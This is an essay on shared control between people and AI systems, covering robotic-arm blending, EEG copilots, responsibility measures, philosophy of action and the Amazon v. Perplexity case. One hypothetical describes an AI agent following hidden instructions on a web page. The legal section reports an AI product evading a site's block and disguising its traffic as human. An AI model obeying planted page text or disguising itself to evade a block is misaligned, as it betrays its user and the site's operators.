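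Some systems therefore adjust α to the disagreement. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended people's joystick commands with those of an AI model that controls a robotic arm from camera images and written instructions. One of their rules sets α by the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When both commands point the same way, the machine's weight, α, is about 0.998, so the machine does nearly everything, but the person then has the least need for control. When the commands are at right angles, α is 0.5, and when they are opposed it drops to about 0.002, so the person takes over. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a rule that also gives the person more weight when the machine is uncertain or when she pushes harder.

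Blending can also produce a movement that nobody wanted. If Noor steers to the right of a vase and the machine steers to the left, the average may take the arm straight into the vase. The collision would result from the blending rule, which the designers chose. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two of their three rules carry this kind of risk.

### Guessing the goal

The machine needs a target before it can generate its own command, so *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into estimating what the person intends, planning a movement, and blending the machine's command with the person's.

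Suppose Noor is equally likely to be reaching for a glass or a phone, and is three times more likely to nudge the joystick to the right if she wants the glass than if she wants the phone. After one nudge to the right, the odds that she wants the glass are 3 to 1. After two, they are 9 to 1, and the machine starts steering towards the glass. Noor's two nudges are a small part of a movement that lasts several seconds, but they determined which object the machine steered towards.

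The machine might instead base its starting odds on her habits. If she has reached for the phone nine times out of ten, the first of the same two nudges leaves the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the phone, and the second only makes them even. The speech implant that changed the farmer's "goat" to "coat" was also biased towards the usual request.

Designs differ in how much control they leave to the person. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) contrasts direct control, where the user gives each movement command, with goal selection, where the system infers the goal and carries out the action. Under goal selection, Noor is in much the same position as the user who tells an AI agent to buy a named kettle, because she sets the goal and the machine chooses the path and executes it. If the machine infers the wrong goal, she has to notice and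 push back, and whether pushing back works depends on α.

### An AI copilot for brain signals

Goal inference helps most when the person's own signal is weak. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, using an interface that records the brain's electrical activity through a cap on the head (EEG). According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. A decoder turned their EEG into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, and an AI "copilot" helped complete those movements. A co-author explains in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that the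 copilot inferred intent from the surroundings (through a video feed, for example), the dynamics of the task, the user's earlier control and the decoder's current output.

In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on each for half a second. The paralysed man did almost four times as well with the copilot as without it, according to the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*. In the other task, participants used the arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table. The paralysed man needed about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it.

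Lee and colleagues also ran trials with a single block. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other participants' successes rose from 10 to 25 of 32 trials, from 12 to 30 of 32, and from 3 to 8 of 16. With the copilot, the arm picked up a block automatically once it came within 2.54 cm of the block's centre, so the participants had to steer it to the right place but not control the grasp. In one early four-block trial, the arm passed over the block that the paralysed man was supposed to take next and picked up another one.

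EEG caps also pick up eye movements, so a decoder might follow a person's gaze. To prevent this, the researchers trained the decoder on a task in which a prompt such as "Left Leg" appeared at places unrelated to the requested movement. They could not reliably recover the prompt's position from the decoder's internal signals, which is good evidence that participants steered by attempting or imagining movements and not by looking. However, the researchers selected participants whose EEG responded clearly to such attempts, and Fernández points out that the study included only one patient and no everyday tasks.

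An improvement with the copilot doesn't show how much the copilot could have done alone. If each single-block trial required moving one of four specified blocks to one of four marked places, an arm that picked both at random would succeed about twice in 32 trials. Ten successes is well above that, which suggests the man's brain signals made a difference. A proper control would feed the copilot signals with no information about the target, such as a recording of someone at rest, and count the successes.

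Zhou and colleagues measured what their AI model could do alone. Fourteen able-bodied people tried the system in simulation, and thirteen of them used a real arm, for tasks such as stacking cups. The table gives the share of successful attempts.

| Who controlled the arm | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend whenever the person steers | 44.0% | 64.3% |
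| α set by the angle between commands | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Full takeover whenever the person steers | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The best combinations did far better than either the person or the model alone, so both contributions mattered. The equal blend gave no improvement in simulation, probably because one task required people to push steadily against the machine, as Noor does in the row where the arm stands still.

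The experimenter can also apply the message-passing test to movement by hiding the goal from the machine. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) describes simulated tasks in which the "pilot" knows the target but the copilot does not. If the pair still hits the target much more often than chance allows, the choice of target must have come from the pilot. In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) suggests keeping the decoded brain signals the same and varying only the assistance. She worries that a copilot that dominates the movement can improve the score while leaving the user's agency and responsibility unclear.

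### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on the person's contribution:

human share = H(outcome, given the machine's information) / H(outcome)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. The denominator is the total uncertainty about what will happen, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once you know everything the machine has measured, worked out and selected. The idea is that the person must have decided whatever the machine's information doesn't determine.

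Suppose a cursor has eight equally likely targets. Identifying the right one takes three yes-or-no questions, so the total uncertainty is 3 bits.

| What the machine can tell in advance | Uncertainty left | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 1 |
| The target is one of four | 2 bits | 2/3 |
| The target is one of two | 1 bit | 1/3 |
| Which target it is | 0 bits | 0 |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to systems such as autonomous weapons, where a person may have to approve what the machine recommends. An operator who follows every recommendation has a share of zero, even though he formally makes the final decision.

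The measure works less well for a person's own wishes. Suppose Noor takes the glass at eight every morning, and the machine has learned this so well that its prediction is never wrong. By this measure, her share of control is then zero. Yet the choice is still hers, because she wants the glass, steers towards it, and would get the phone if she steered towards that instead.

Her share would also be zero if the machine fetched the glass at eight whatever she did with the joystick. The ratio is the same in both cases, although most people would call the movement hers in the first and the machine's in the second. Telling the cases apart requires seeing what happens on a morning when Noor wants the phone, much as Leila's friend varied whether she wanted to give a refund.

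The ratio can also overstate the user's control. If an EEG cap comes loose and the cursor drifts to a random target, none of the copilot's information predicts the outcome, so the user gets a share of 1 despite controlling nothing. Douer and Meyer rule this out by assuming no noise inside the system, which is a poor assumption for EEG. The ratio also depends on what counts as "the machine's information". If that includes the decoder's output, a perfect decoder reduces every user's share to zero, because its output already contains the user's choice.

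Douer and Meyer propose the ratio as a measure of average causal contribution over many future events, which they distinguish from the operator's assigned duties. A designer can use the ratio to see how much a system depends on its user. Whether a particular movement is the user's own depends more on whether it would have changed if she had chosen differently.

### Feeling in control and judging oneself in control

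In a later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer also consider how responsible people feel. This feeling is closely related to what psychologists call the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. The sense of agency includes an immediate feeling ("I did that") and a later judgement about who caused what.

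Researchers can ask people whether they judge themselves to be in control. To study the feeling of control, researchers often use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. If people underestimate the gap, researchers take this as a sign that they felt in control.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used both methods to study people giving a computer an instruction. The second of its two online experiments analysed data from 47 people playing a simple game. The player pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way and won or lost ten points. The arrow keys let the player choose the direction, while the space bar made the computer choose it at random. Players estimated the time either between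 the key press and the voice or between the voice and the movement.

Players underestimated the delay between their key press and the voice, which suggests that they felt in control of the computer's response. They did not underestimate the delay before the character moved, whether or not they had chosen its direction. However, they mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction with the arrow keys, and mostly said that they had not when they had used the space bar, even if they had won points.

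The result for feeling is less certain than the one for judgement. The computer's voice, not an action by the player, marked the start of the gap before the movement, so the gap may be a poor test of how players felt about the result of their own key press. The game also can't show whether people accept responsibility for bad results they ordered, because players who had a choice went for the points more than 99 percent of the time.

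Other experiments show that people can feel more or less control than they have. *Mine Works Better* reviews studies in which people felt that they were moving something through a brain-computer interface when they had no control over it. In one of them, participants controlled a robot through an interface that actually responded 80 percent of the time, and rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the researchers added fake successes to bring the rate to 90 percent, the rating rose to 4.6. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found that people felt less agency when what they saw differed from their decoded brain activity. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier study by Coyle and others in which heavy computer assistance weakened people's sense of agency even though it helped them reach their goals.

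In interviews for *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users tended to feel that they were the agent when the device did what they had in mind. A copilot that guesses well can produce that match with little input from the user, so the feeling of control is weak evidence of control. A considered judgement can also be wrong, as Leila's was, but the person making it can at least consider whether she or the computer chose the direction.

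People may also value control for its own sake. Zhou and colleagues tested their system at home with a man with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) who was very experienced with robotic arms. On the real arm, shared control was 15.5 percent faster than steering alone and succeeded just as often. But he found shared control more work and ranked steering alone first.

### Are these movements the user's actions?

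A person can move a robotic arm through a brain-computer interface without moving a muscle, which fits poorly with the law's usual definition of action as "willed bodily movement". Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu (2020), in *When Thinking is Doing*, argue that the law should widen this definition and generally treat such movements like any other action, though they think some cases differ significantly. This seems right for the man in the UCLA study when the arm went to the block he was steering towards, because he had a goal, tried to reach it, and could see whether the arm was moving as he intended.

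*Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues, to the contrary, that what people currently do through these interfaces does not meet the conditions for intentional physical action. One theory it considers defines physical actions as bodily movements causally related to a person's intentions. Taken literally, that definition excludes moving a robotic arm, because the arm is not part of the body. But people who defined action as bodily movement had little reason to consider anyone who could act without moving their body, so the definition is weak evidence that the UCLA participant was not acting.

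Steinert and colleagues take a position in between, holding that only some of the events that people bring about through these interfaces are actions. For example, when an interface sounds an alarm because a driver's attention has dropped, it responds to her brain activity, but sounding the alarm is not her action. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* objects that Steinert and colleagues explain when a user *experiences* something as an action, not when it is one, and proposes looking at the user's intentions. The experiments with fake successes support this distinction, since participants experienced agency over movements they had not produced.

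Many interfaces work by detecting imagined movements, so they can carry out a movement the user never intended. Suppose Noor controls an artificial arm through such an interface and, during dinner, imagines throwing her glass at a guest. If the interface treats this as a command, the arm will throw the glass, although she never decided to do it. People with biological arms can imagine a throw in detail without throwing anything. An interface can restore some of that protection by requiring a separate signal to confirm each movement, but this makes ordinary movements slower.

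*Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* quotes a passage in which Rainey and colleagues also say that it is easier to treat a movement as ordinary action when the person uses the interface because of a disability. This makes attribution depend partly on whether the person needs the interface, which is no more convincing here than it was for golf carts.

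The public seems to side with those who call these movements actions. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey that found strong support for the view that people who use such an interface are acting and are responsible for what they do. Users tend to deny responsibility when the result is unsuccessful or harmful. Their denials may be self-serving, but users also know better than most people how often the device misreads them.

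Ethicists disagree about who should answer for movements that result when a brain-computer interface misreads its user. Some of the ethicists covered in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* would hold the user responsible for unintended movements, as a driver is for a car or an owner for a dog, while others would treat them as faults in the device. The comparison with dogs concerns accountability and leaves open whether the movement was the user's own action, since an owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog did the biting.

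## Philosophical accounts of acting through a tool or a delegate

If a dog slips its lead and bites the postman, few people would say that its owner attacked him, but many would say so if she had set the dog on him. Philosophers of action have tried to explain this difference, but most of them had fingers, notebooks and human helpers in mind, so it isn't obvious what their accounts imply for software.

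Two examples help compare these accounts. Amara tells an AI agent to buy a particular steel kettle, and the agent finds a seller, pays and arranges delivery. The next day she writes, "Find my brother a birthday present for up to £40 and send it to him." The agent reads her old messages to her brother, chooses binoculars, and sends them with a card in her name. Both times she closes her laptop after giving the instruction. She learns about the binoculars when her brother thanks her for them.

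### Intention under a description

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down, working a pump that fills a house's tank with poisoned water and so poisons the people inside. She thought that he performs one action, which has several descriptions and may be intentional under only some of them. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, turned this idea into a test of whether something is a person's action at all. (He rejected much else in her account, as Hunter, in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, points out.)

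Suppose a man deliberately empties his cup, thinking that it holds tea, and it turns out to be coffee. He didn't intend to spill coffee, but he did intend to empty the cup, and those are the same event, so spilling the coffee is his action. If somebody jogs his arm, it isn't. Applied to Amara's kettle, the argument goes like this:

1. An event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description.
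2. Describing an action by its effects gives it a new description but doesn't add a second action.
3. Amara intentionally taps "send", and this causes a kettle to be bought.
4. So her tapping "send" was also her causing a kettle to be bought.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In one of Davidson's examples, a man flips a switch, which lights the room and alerts a prowler. The man has alerted the prowler, although he didn't know anyone was there. The philosopher Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect, because one can stretch the description of an action to include more and more of its effects.

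By this test, sending the binoculars is Amara's action too, because she intentionally sent her brother a present, even though she didn't intentionally send him binoculars. Similarly, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* believing it to be the *Tirpitz* still sinks the *Bismarck*.

The fourth step is more complicated when the helper makes decisions. In a footnote, Davidson imagines that Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford dead, and Smith does so intentionally. He writes that Jones certainly didn't shoot Clifford, and that we may or may not want to say Jones killed him. Much therefore depends on whether the agent's choice of binoculars is an intentional action of its own or just one more effect, like the path of the torpedo.

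Anscombe's own view is stricter in one respect, because she thought that someone acting intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe it. Amara had to hear about the binoculars from her brother. She also doesn't know whether the kettle order has gone through, but that seems a poor reason to deny that she is buying a kettle. In Davidson's example, a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes may be intentionally making all ten without knowing that he is succeeding.

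### When the right result comes about in the wrong way

The main objection to this account is that someone's intention can accidentally cause what she intended. Davidson borrows a case from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. In Davidson's own case, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire brought about the result he wanted, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call such sequences deviant causal chains.

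An AI agent could easily produce one. Suppose the agent loses track of Amara's order while browsing, then opens a page with hidden text that instructs visiting agents to buy the same kettle she wanted, and follows the instruction. Her order sent the agent shopping and she gets the right kettle, but the purchase matches her order only by luck.

One repair requires that what happens be sensitive to the content of the intention. The hidden text case fails this requirement, since the agent would have bought the kettle even if Amara had asked for a toaster. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses a case by Christopher Peacocke that seems to defeat the repair. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body does just what she intends. Her movements are perfectly sensitive to her intentions, but Peacocke denies that they are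 her actions, because she doesn't originate them. The case raises a similar doubt about whether someone who moves a robotic arm with the help of an AI copilot is performing the movements herself.

John Bishop replied that whether the movement is the patient's own action depends on who receives the feedback. If an assistant merely holds together the wires that connect the patient's nerves, she can still feel her arm moving and correct it. In Peacocke's case, the neurophysiologist gets that information instead. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that the neurophysiologist could pass the information back to the patient. The two would then form one larger system that meets Bishop's conditions, but the movements still wouldn't seem to be the patient's actions.

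Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, puts more weight on the neurophysiologist's power to decide what happens, which he has even if he always goes along with the patient's intentions. Buckareff adds that an implanted device would undermine her action just as much, without the neurophysiologist present, if it carried out her intentions only when they matched its designer's. If this is right, a copilot that helps with whatever target the user picks threatens the user's agency much less than one that helps only with targets the manufacturer approves of.

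These cases concern people's control over their own bodies, and they don't apply neatly to shopping. Someone who sends a human assistant to buy a kettle also depends on the assistant's cooperation, but people would still say she bought the kettle.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for an intention to cause an action, and Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends him on this. The account is still useful without that definition, since most people can see that something has gone wrong in the case of the pigs. But it gives little help with new cases where people's intuitions differ, which is where an account of AI agents would be most useful.

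### Guidance

Harry Frankfurt proposed in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it happens, whatever caused it. Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013) that philosophers should return to this idea, because two well-known examples are convincing only insofar as someone has lost control. In one, a gunman misses his intended victim, but the shot stampedes wild pigs that trample the victim to death. In the other, a climber wants to drop his partner, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his hold.

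Guidance doesn't require constant effort. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who does nothing because he is happy with its speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively. Guidance doesn't require a complex mind either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another of Frankfurt's examples, a spider that directly controls its movements as it walks across a table.

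One objection to the car example is that a driving instructor with her own brake pedal is also ready and able to intervene, but her pupil is the one driving. Frankfurt can answer this because he distinguishes movements that a person guides from movements guided by a mechanism that can't be identified with her. The pupil makes the small corrections that keep the car in its lane, so the pupil is the driver. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that switches to another seller when the first is out of stock is guiding the purchase, even if Amara is watching and ready to press "stop".

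Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, give a version that may be more favorable to delegation. On their view, a person has guidance control of an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons, meaning roughly that the mechanism would have produced something different given good enough reason. A mechanism is her own partly because she takes responsibility for it.

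Amara's agent might well respond to reasons. It would presumably refuse to pay £900 for the kettle, and it might decide against the binoculars if her brother had just written that he'd bought a pair. She could also take responsibility for whatever it does. But a manager can do the same for a sensible assistant, and this doesn't make the assistant's decisions the manager's own. A defender of Fischer and Ravizza could answer that their theory concerns mechanisms that produce the person's *own* behaviour, such as her practical reasoning. That is a fair answer to the manager example, but it makes the theory of little help with AI agents, because we would first have to know whether the purchase is Amara's own behaviour.

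*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes recent theories that explain action in terms of guidance rather than causes. It argues that Anscombe's approach better accounts for the passive and habitual actions those theories were meant to explain.

### The extended mind

If a device were part of the person, she wouldn't need to delegate anything to it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this possibility in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Inga, who has no such disease, remembers the address. The argument has three steps:

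1. If something outside the head does a job that we would count as thinking or remembering if it happened inside, it is part of the person's mind.
2. Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.
3. So the address was among Otto's beliefs before he looked it up.

Clark and Chalmers don't want every telephone directory to count as part of someone's mind, so they list features that make the notebook special. Otto always has it with him and rarely acts without it, he can get at the information easily, and he trusts what he reads automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure this last feature is necessary.

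Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that being closely connected to a mind is different from being part of one. Clark replied that the argument had always relied on the notebook's role in guiding what Otto does, not on mere connection. This reply won't persuade people who think that only brains can have real beliefs, but it does at least show that the argument isn't a simple confusion.

An AI agent on Amara's phone could easily be available at all times, but an agent with its own view of the task has difficulty meeting the condition of trust. If she considers each suggestion critically, she is treating the agent as an adviser. If she accepts everything automatically, she meets the condition, but she hasn't accepted the content beforehand, whereas Otto had accepted his notebook entries. Her shopping list, with the kettle on it, is a good candidate for a part of her mind, but the thought that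 her brother would like binoculars isn't, because she had never had it.

An agent with its own view could meet the conditions about availability and trust, but treating its view as Amara's would require a much looser theory than the one that fits Otto. A good objection is that people's own brains also come up with ideas they have never accepted. If Amara had woken up with a hunch about binoculars, it would have been her hunch, and dropping the fourth condition would allow for that. Clark and Chalmers even suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could hold a customer's beliefs about the meals she likes. But remembering what a customer likes is different from deciding that she should try something new. Amara's hunches also tend to change along with what she cares about, while the agent's ideas may change because its developer released a new model.

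### Proxy agency

A company announces layoffs when its spokesperson announces them, and nobody supposes that the spokesperson is part of the company's mind. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains such cases by status. A piece of wood is a king in chess only because the players accept it as one, and a spokesperson's words are the company's announcement only because the company and its audience accept them as that. For one person to act through another in this way:

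1. The first person (the principal) must authorise the second (the proxy) to do certain things.
2. The people they deal with must accept the arrangement.
3. Those people must be able to recognise when the proxy is acting in that role.

If all this is in place, the principal counts as doing what the proxy does within its authority. Of these conditions, authorisation matters most. When a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's property, everyone accepts the guardian's signature, but Ludwig points out that we don't say the child is buying and selling. The man with dementia whose AI agent guesses what groceries he needs is in a similar position, unless he set up the arrangement while he still could.

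A principal may leave many decisions to the proxy. If an investor gives someone a power of attorney and tells her to use her judgement, he counts as buying the shares she picks. He is intentionally managing his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. The same distinction fits the birthday present well. Amara intentionally gave her brother a present, which happened to be binoculars, but she didn't intentionally give him binoculars.

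It is less clear that software can have the required status. Ludwig's proxies are people who accept a role and use their own judgement in it, and it is doubtful that an AI agent accepts anything. But objects such as banknotes and royal seals can have a status too. A royal seal makes a letter the king's order even though the seal accepts nothing. An AI agent's orders could work the same way if Amara authorised the agent to spend her money within limits, and if sellers could identify such orders and agreed to treat them as their customers' orders. A shop that bans AI agents has not agreed to this. The comparison fits the kettle better than the binoculars, because a seal doesn't decide what the letter says.

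One worry is that people often authorise things without knowing what they are. Someone taps "allow" on a screen of permissions, and the agent passes parts of the job to other agents she has never heard of. Ludwig considers the related problem of people who join an organisation without knowing how it works. He answers that they can still accept its structure, just as one can accept a contract without reading the fine print. That seems right about who entered into the contract, but it is a weaker answer to whether the signer did everything the fine print permits.

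Ludwig also observes that some verbs don't allow a proxy. You can sell a house through someone else, but you can't butter your bread by having someone butter it for you. Citizens act through their legislators without voting on the bills themselves. Many disputes over AI agents may depend on which verb is used. Amara *bought* the kettle and *gave* her brother binoculars, but she didn't *choose* the binoculars or *shop around* for the kettle.

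*Proxy Responsibility* (2026) treats what a person and their proxy do as a collective act and asks what each can be responsible for. If the proxy is software, there may be no second party who can be responsible.

### Why an act can be mine without being my achievement

Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), evaluates an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target *because* of the skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, and the archer can't take credit for the hit. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) adds that an achievement has to be difficult as well as competently caused.

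Amara gave her brother a present he loves, but it was a success because the agent was good at guessing his tastes. The success doesn't reflect her skill at choosing presents, so she earns no credit for that. Giving the present was still her own act, because acting doesn't require skill. Someone who chooses a terrible present and gives it has also acted.

The two chess players fit this account: Ines's good moves are apt, and Paul's are not.

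Jennifer Lackey raised a well-known difficulty for Sosa, who uses the idea to explain knowledge. A visitor to Chicago asks the first passer-by the way to a famous tower and gets perfect directions. He now knows the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. Sosa answers that credit can be partial, as when a quarterback's pass leads to a touchdown that owes more to the whole team's competence. Amara can claim a little credit if she took care to pick a reliable agent, or if her messages to her brother showed enough interest in his life for the agent to learn from them.

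The distinction between acts and achievements may also be less sharp than this. Di Nucci quotes an analysis by Alfred Mele and Paul Moser on which someone acts intentionally only if, among other things, she has suitably reliable control over whether she succeeds. A beginner who hits the bull's eye with her first arrow would then have shot the arrow intentionally but not hit the bull's eye intentionally. So some competence may be necessary for acting intentionally, and not just for credit. But it needn't be the kind of competence that people admire. Amara's skill in asking is enough for her to buy a kettle intentionally, because she can reliably get one by asking a good agent.

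### Answerability

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, describes authorship of AI-assisted work as a position of "giving and asking for reasons". The author is the person who can defend the work, respond to challenges and revise or retract it. For Cao, a person can hand over technical execution and remain the author as long as she doesn't hand over judgement, and the number of steps she carries out herself matters little. Someone who can't paint may leave all the painting to an AI system and still be the author if her judgement governs the theme and the structure, while someone who tries dozens of prompts may only be reacting to whatever comes back.

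However, people can make up reasons afterwards. A user shown a striking picture may say it is exactly what she wanted. Cao replies that the reason must have made a difference while the work was developing. If a director says she cares about restraint, but would have kept the same scenes had she cared about spectacle, restraint isn't why the scenes are there. Cao adapts this requirement from work on meaningful human control, and adds that the person must be able to change her reasons as she goes, think about them, and take the work in a direction the system didn't offer. On Cao's view, meeting all of these conditions still doesn't guarantee authorship.

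The opposite worry is that this favours articulate people. Many good artists can say only that "something is wrong here". Cao allows for this, as long as the feeling shows up consistently in what they reject and revise.

Predicting what someone would choose is also different from acting on her reasons. Cao writes that a system may know that someone used to like blue without understanding why she has reason to use blue in this particular work. Amara's agent could predict very well what she would have bought her brother and still not act on any reason she has now. If he asks, "Why binoculars?", she can guess, but her guess played no part in the choice.

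### The two errands side by side

The table applies each account to the two errands as they happened, with the laptop closed.

| Account | The kettle | The binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Amara bought it intentionally | She sent a present intentionally, but not binoculars |
| Guidance | She guided the instruction, not the purchase | She guided the instruction, not the purchase |
| Extended mind | The wish for this kettle was hers, even if her phone stored it | The idea was the agent's |
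| Proxy agency | She bought it, if the seller accepts the agent's orders as hers | She gave them, but didn't intentionally give binoculars |
| Achievement | Little to take credit for | The good choice was not her achievement |
| Answerability | She can say why she wanted this one | She can say why she sent a present, but not why this one |

Unlike the other accounts, the guidance account treats the two errands alike. She had closed her laptop both times, so she could not have corrected either purchase as it took place. This seems too strict in the case of the kettle. Someone who posts a letter has certainly sent it, even though she can't control its delivery. A defender of the guidance account can reply that her action was posting the letter and that the delivery was a consequence, but would then need premises like Davidson's to connect the two.

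The other accounts separate the errands, mostly at the point where the agent's judgement replaced hers, but they differ on what follows. On the intention and proxy-agency accounts, she is still the giver of the binoculars, which is probably what matters to her brother if he only wants to know whom to thank. But if he was touched that she had noticed his interest in birds, he was giving her credit for something the agent did.

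Suppose instead that the agent had shown Amara the binoculars before buying them. If she had thought, "Yes, he's always talking about that heron," and would have turned down a drone, she would have sent binoculars intentionally, and her reason would have affected what was sent. She could also have stopped the purchase. She would deserve credit for recognising a good present, but not for thinking of it. If she had tapped "approve" without looking, she would have authorised this particular purchase but still couldn't answer her brother's question.

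## Who acts in law when an AI agent follows an instruction

English law has long let someone else sign a will for the testator (the person whose will it is), with the signature counting as the testator's own. Section 9 of the Wills Act 1837 requires the other person to sign "in his presence and by his direction". The testator must also intend the signature to give effect to the will, and must make or acknowledge it in front of two witnesses present at the same time.

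In *Barrett v Bem* (2012), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales had to decide what counts as a direction. Martin Lavin, who was dying in hospital, tried to sign a will that left everything to his sister. His hand shook too much, so she signed for him. The court rejected the will because there was no evidence that he had asked her to, by word or gesture, and allowing her to sign was not enough.

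These conditions leave the helper almost nothing to decide, and the testator is there to object if the helper departs from the instruction. An AI agent usually works out of its user's sight and chooses some of the means itself, so the old rule doesn't settle whose act the result is.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Suppose Amara had asked the Assistant to find a steel kettle on Amazon. It would have taken screenshots of her browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which would have sent back instructions for navigating the site. It could also have worked inside her password-protected Amazon account.

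Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told it that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Amazon's account, as summarised by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got round it within 24 hours. Perplexity also chose not to label the Assistant's traffic as coming from an AI agent. A label would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports Amazon's argument that Perplexity was secretly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing.

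Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the federal law required Amazon to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

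On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on. She thought the question was close, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but found that Amazon would probably win because its customers' permission could not replace its own. The order never took effect. *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold a week later.

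At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Stockopedia reported him saying that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". On 4 August 2026 he and his two colleagues lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote for all three that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

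### Why Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). One of them had asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The campaign group EFF, which supported Perplexity in the case, observes that the judges no longer needed to answer that question once they had classed the Assistant as a tool.

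But this rules out only the Assistant. The definition of "whoever" that the judges cited includes companies, so Perplexity itself could still have accessed Amazon through its tool.

The judges cleared Perplexity because of the route the traffic took. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering it. Perplexity's servers exchanged messages only with the user's computer, and only that computer exchanged messages with Amazon's servers. The judges held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, count as entering Amazon's system.

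The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, the customers who had asked for it might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. They doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise people for shopping with an AI browser.

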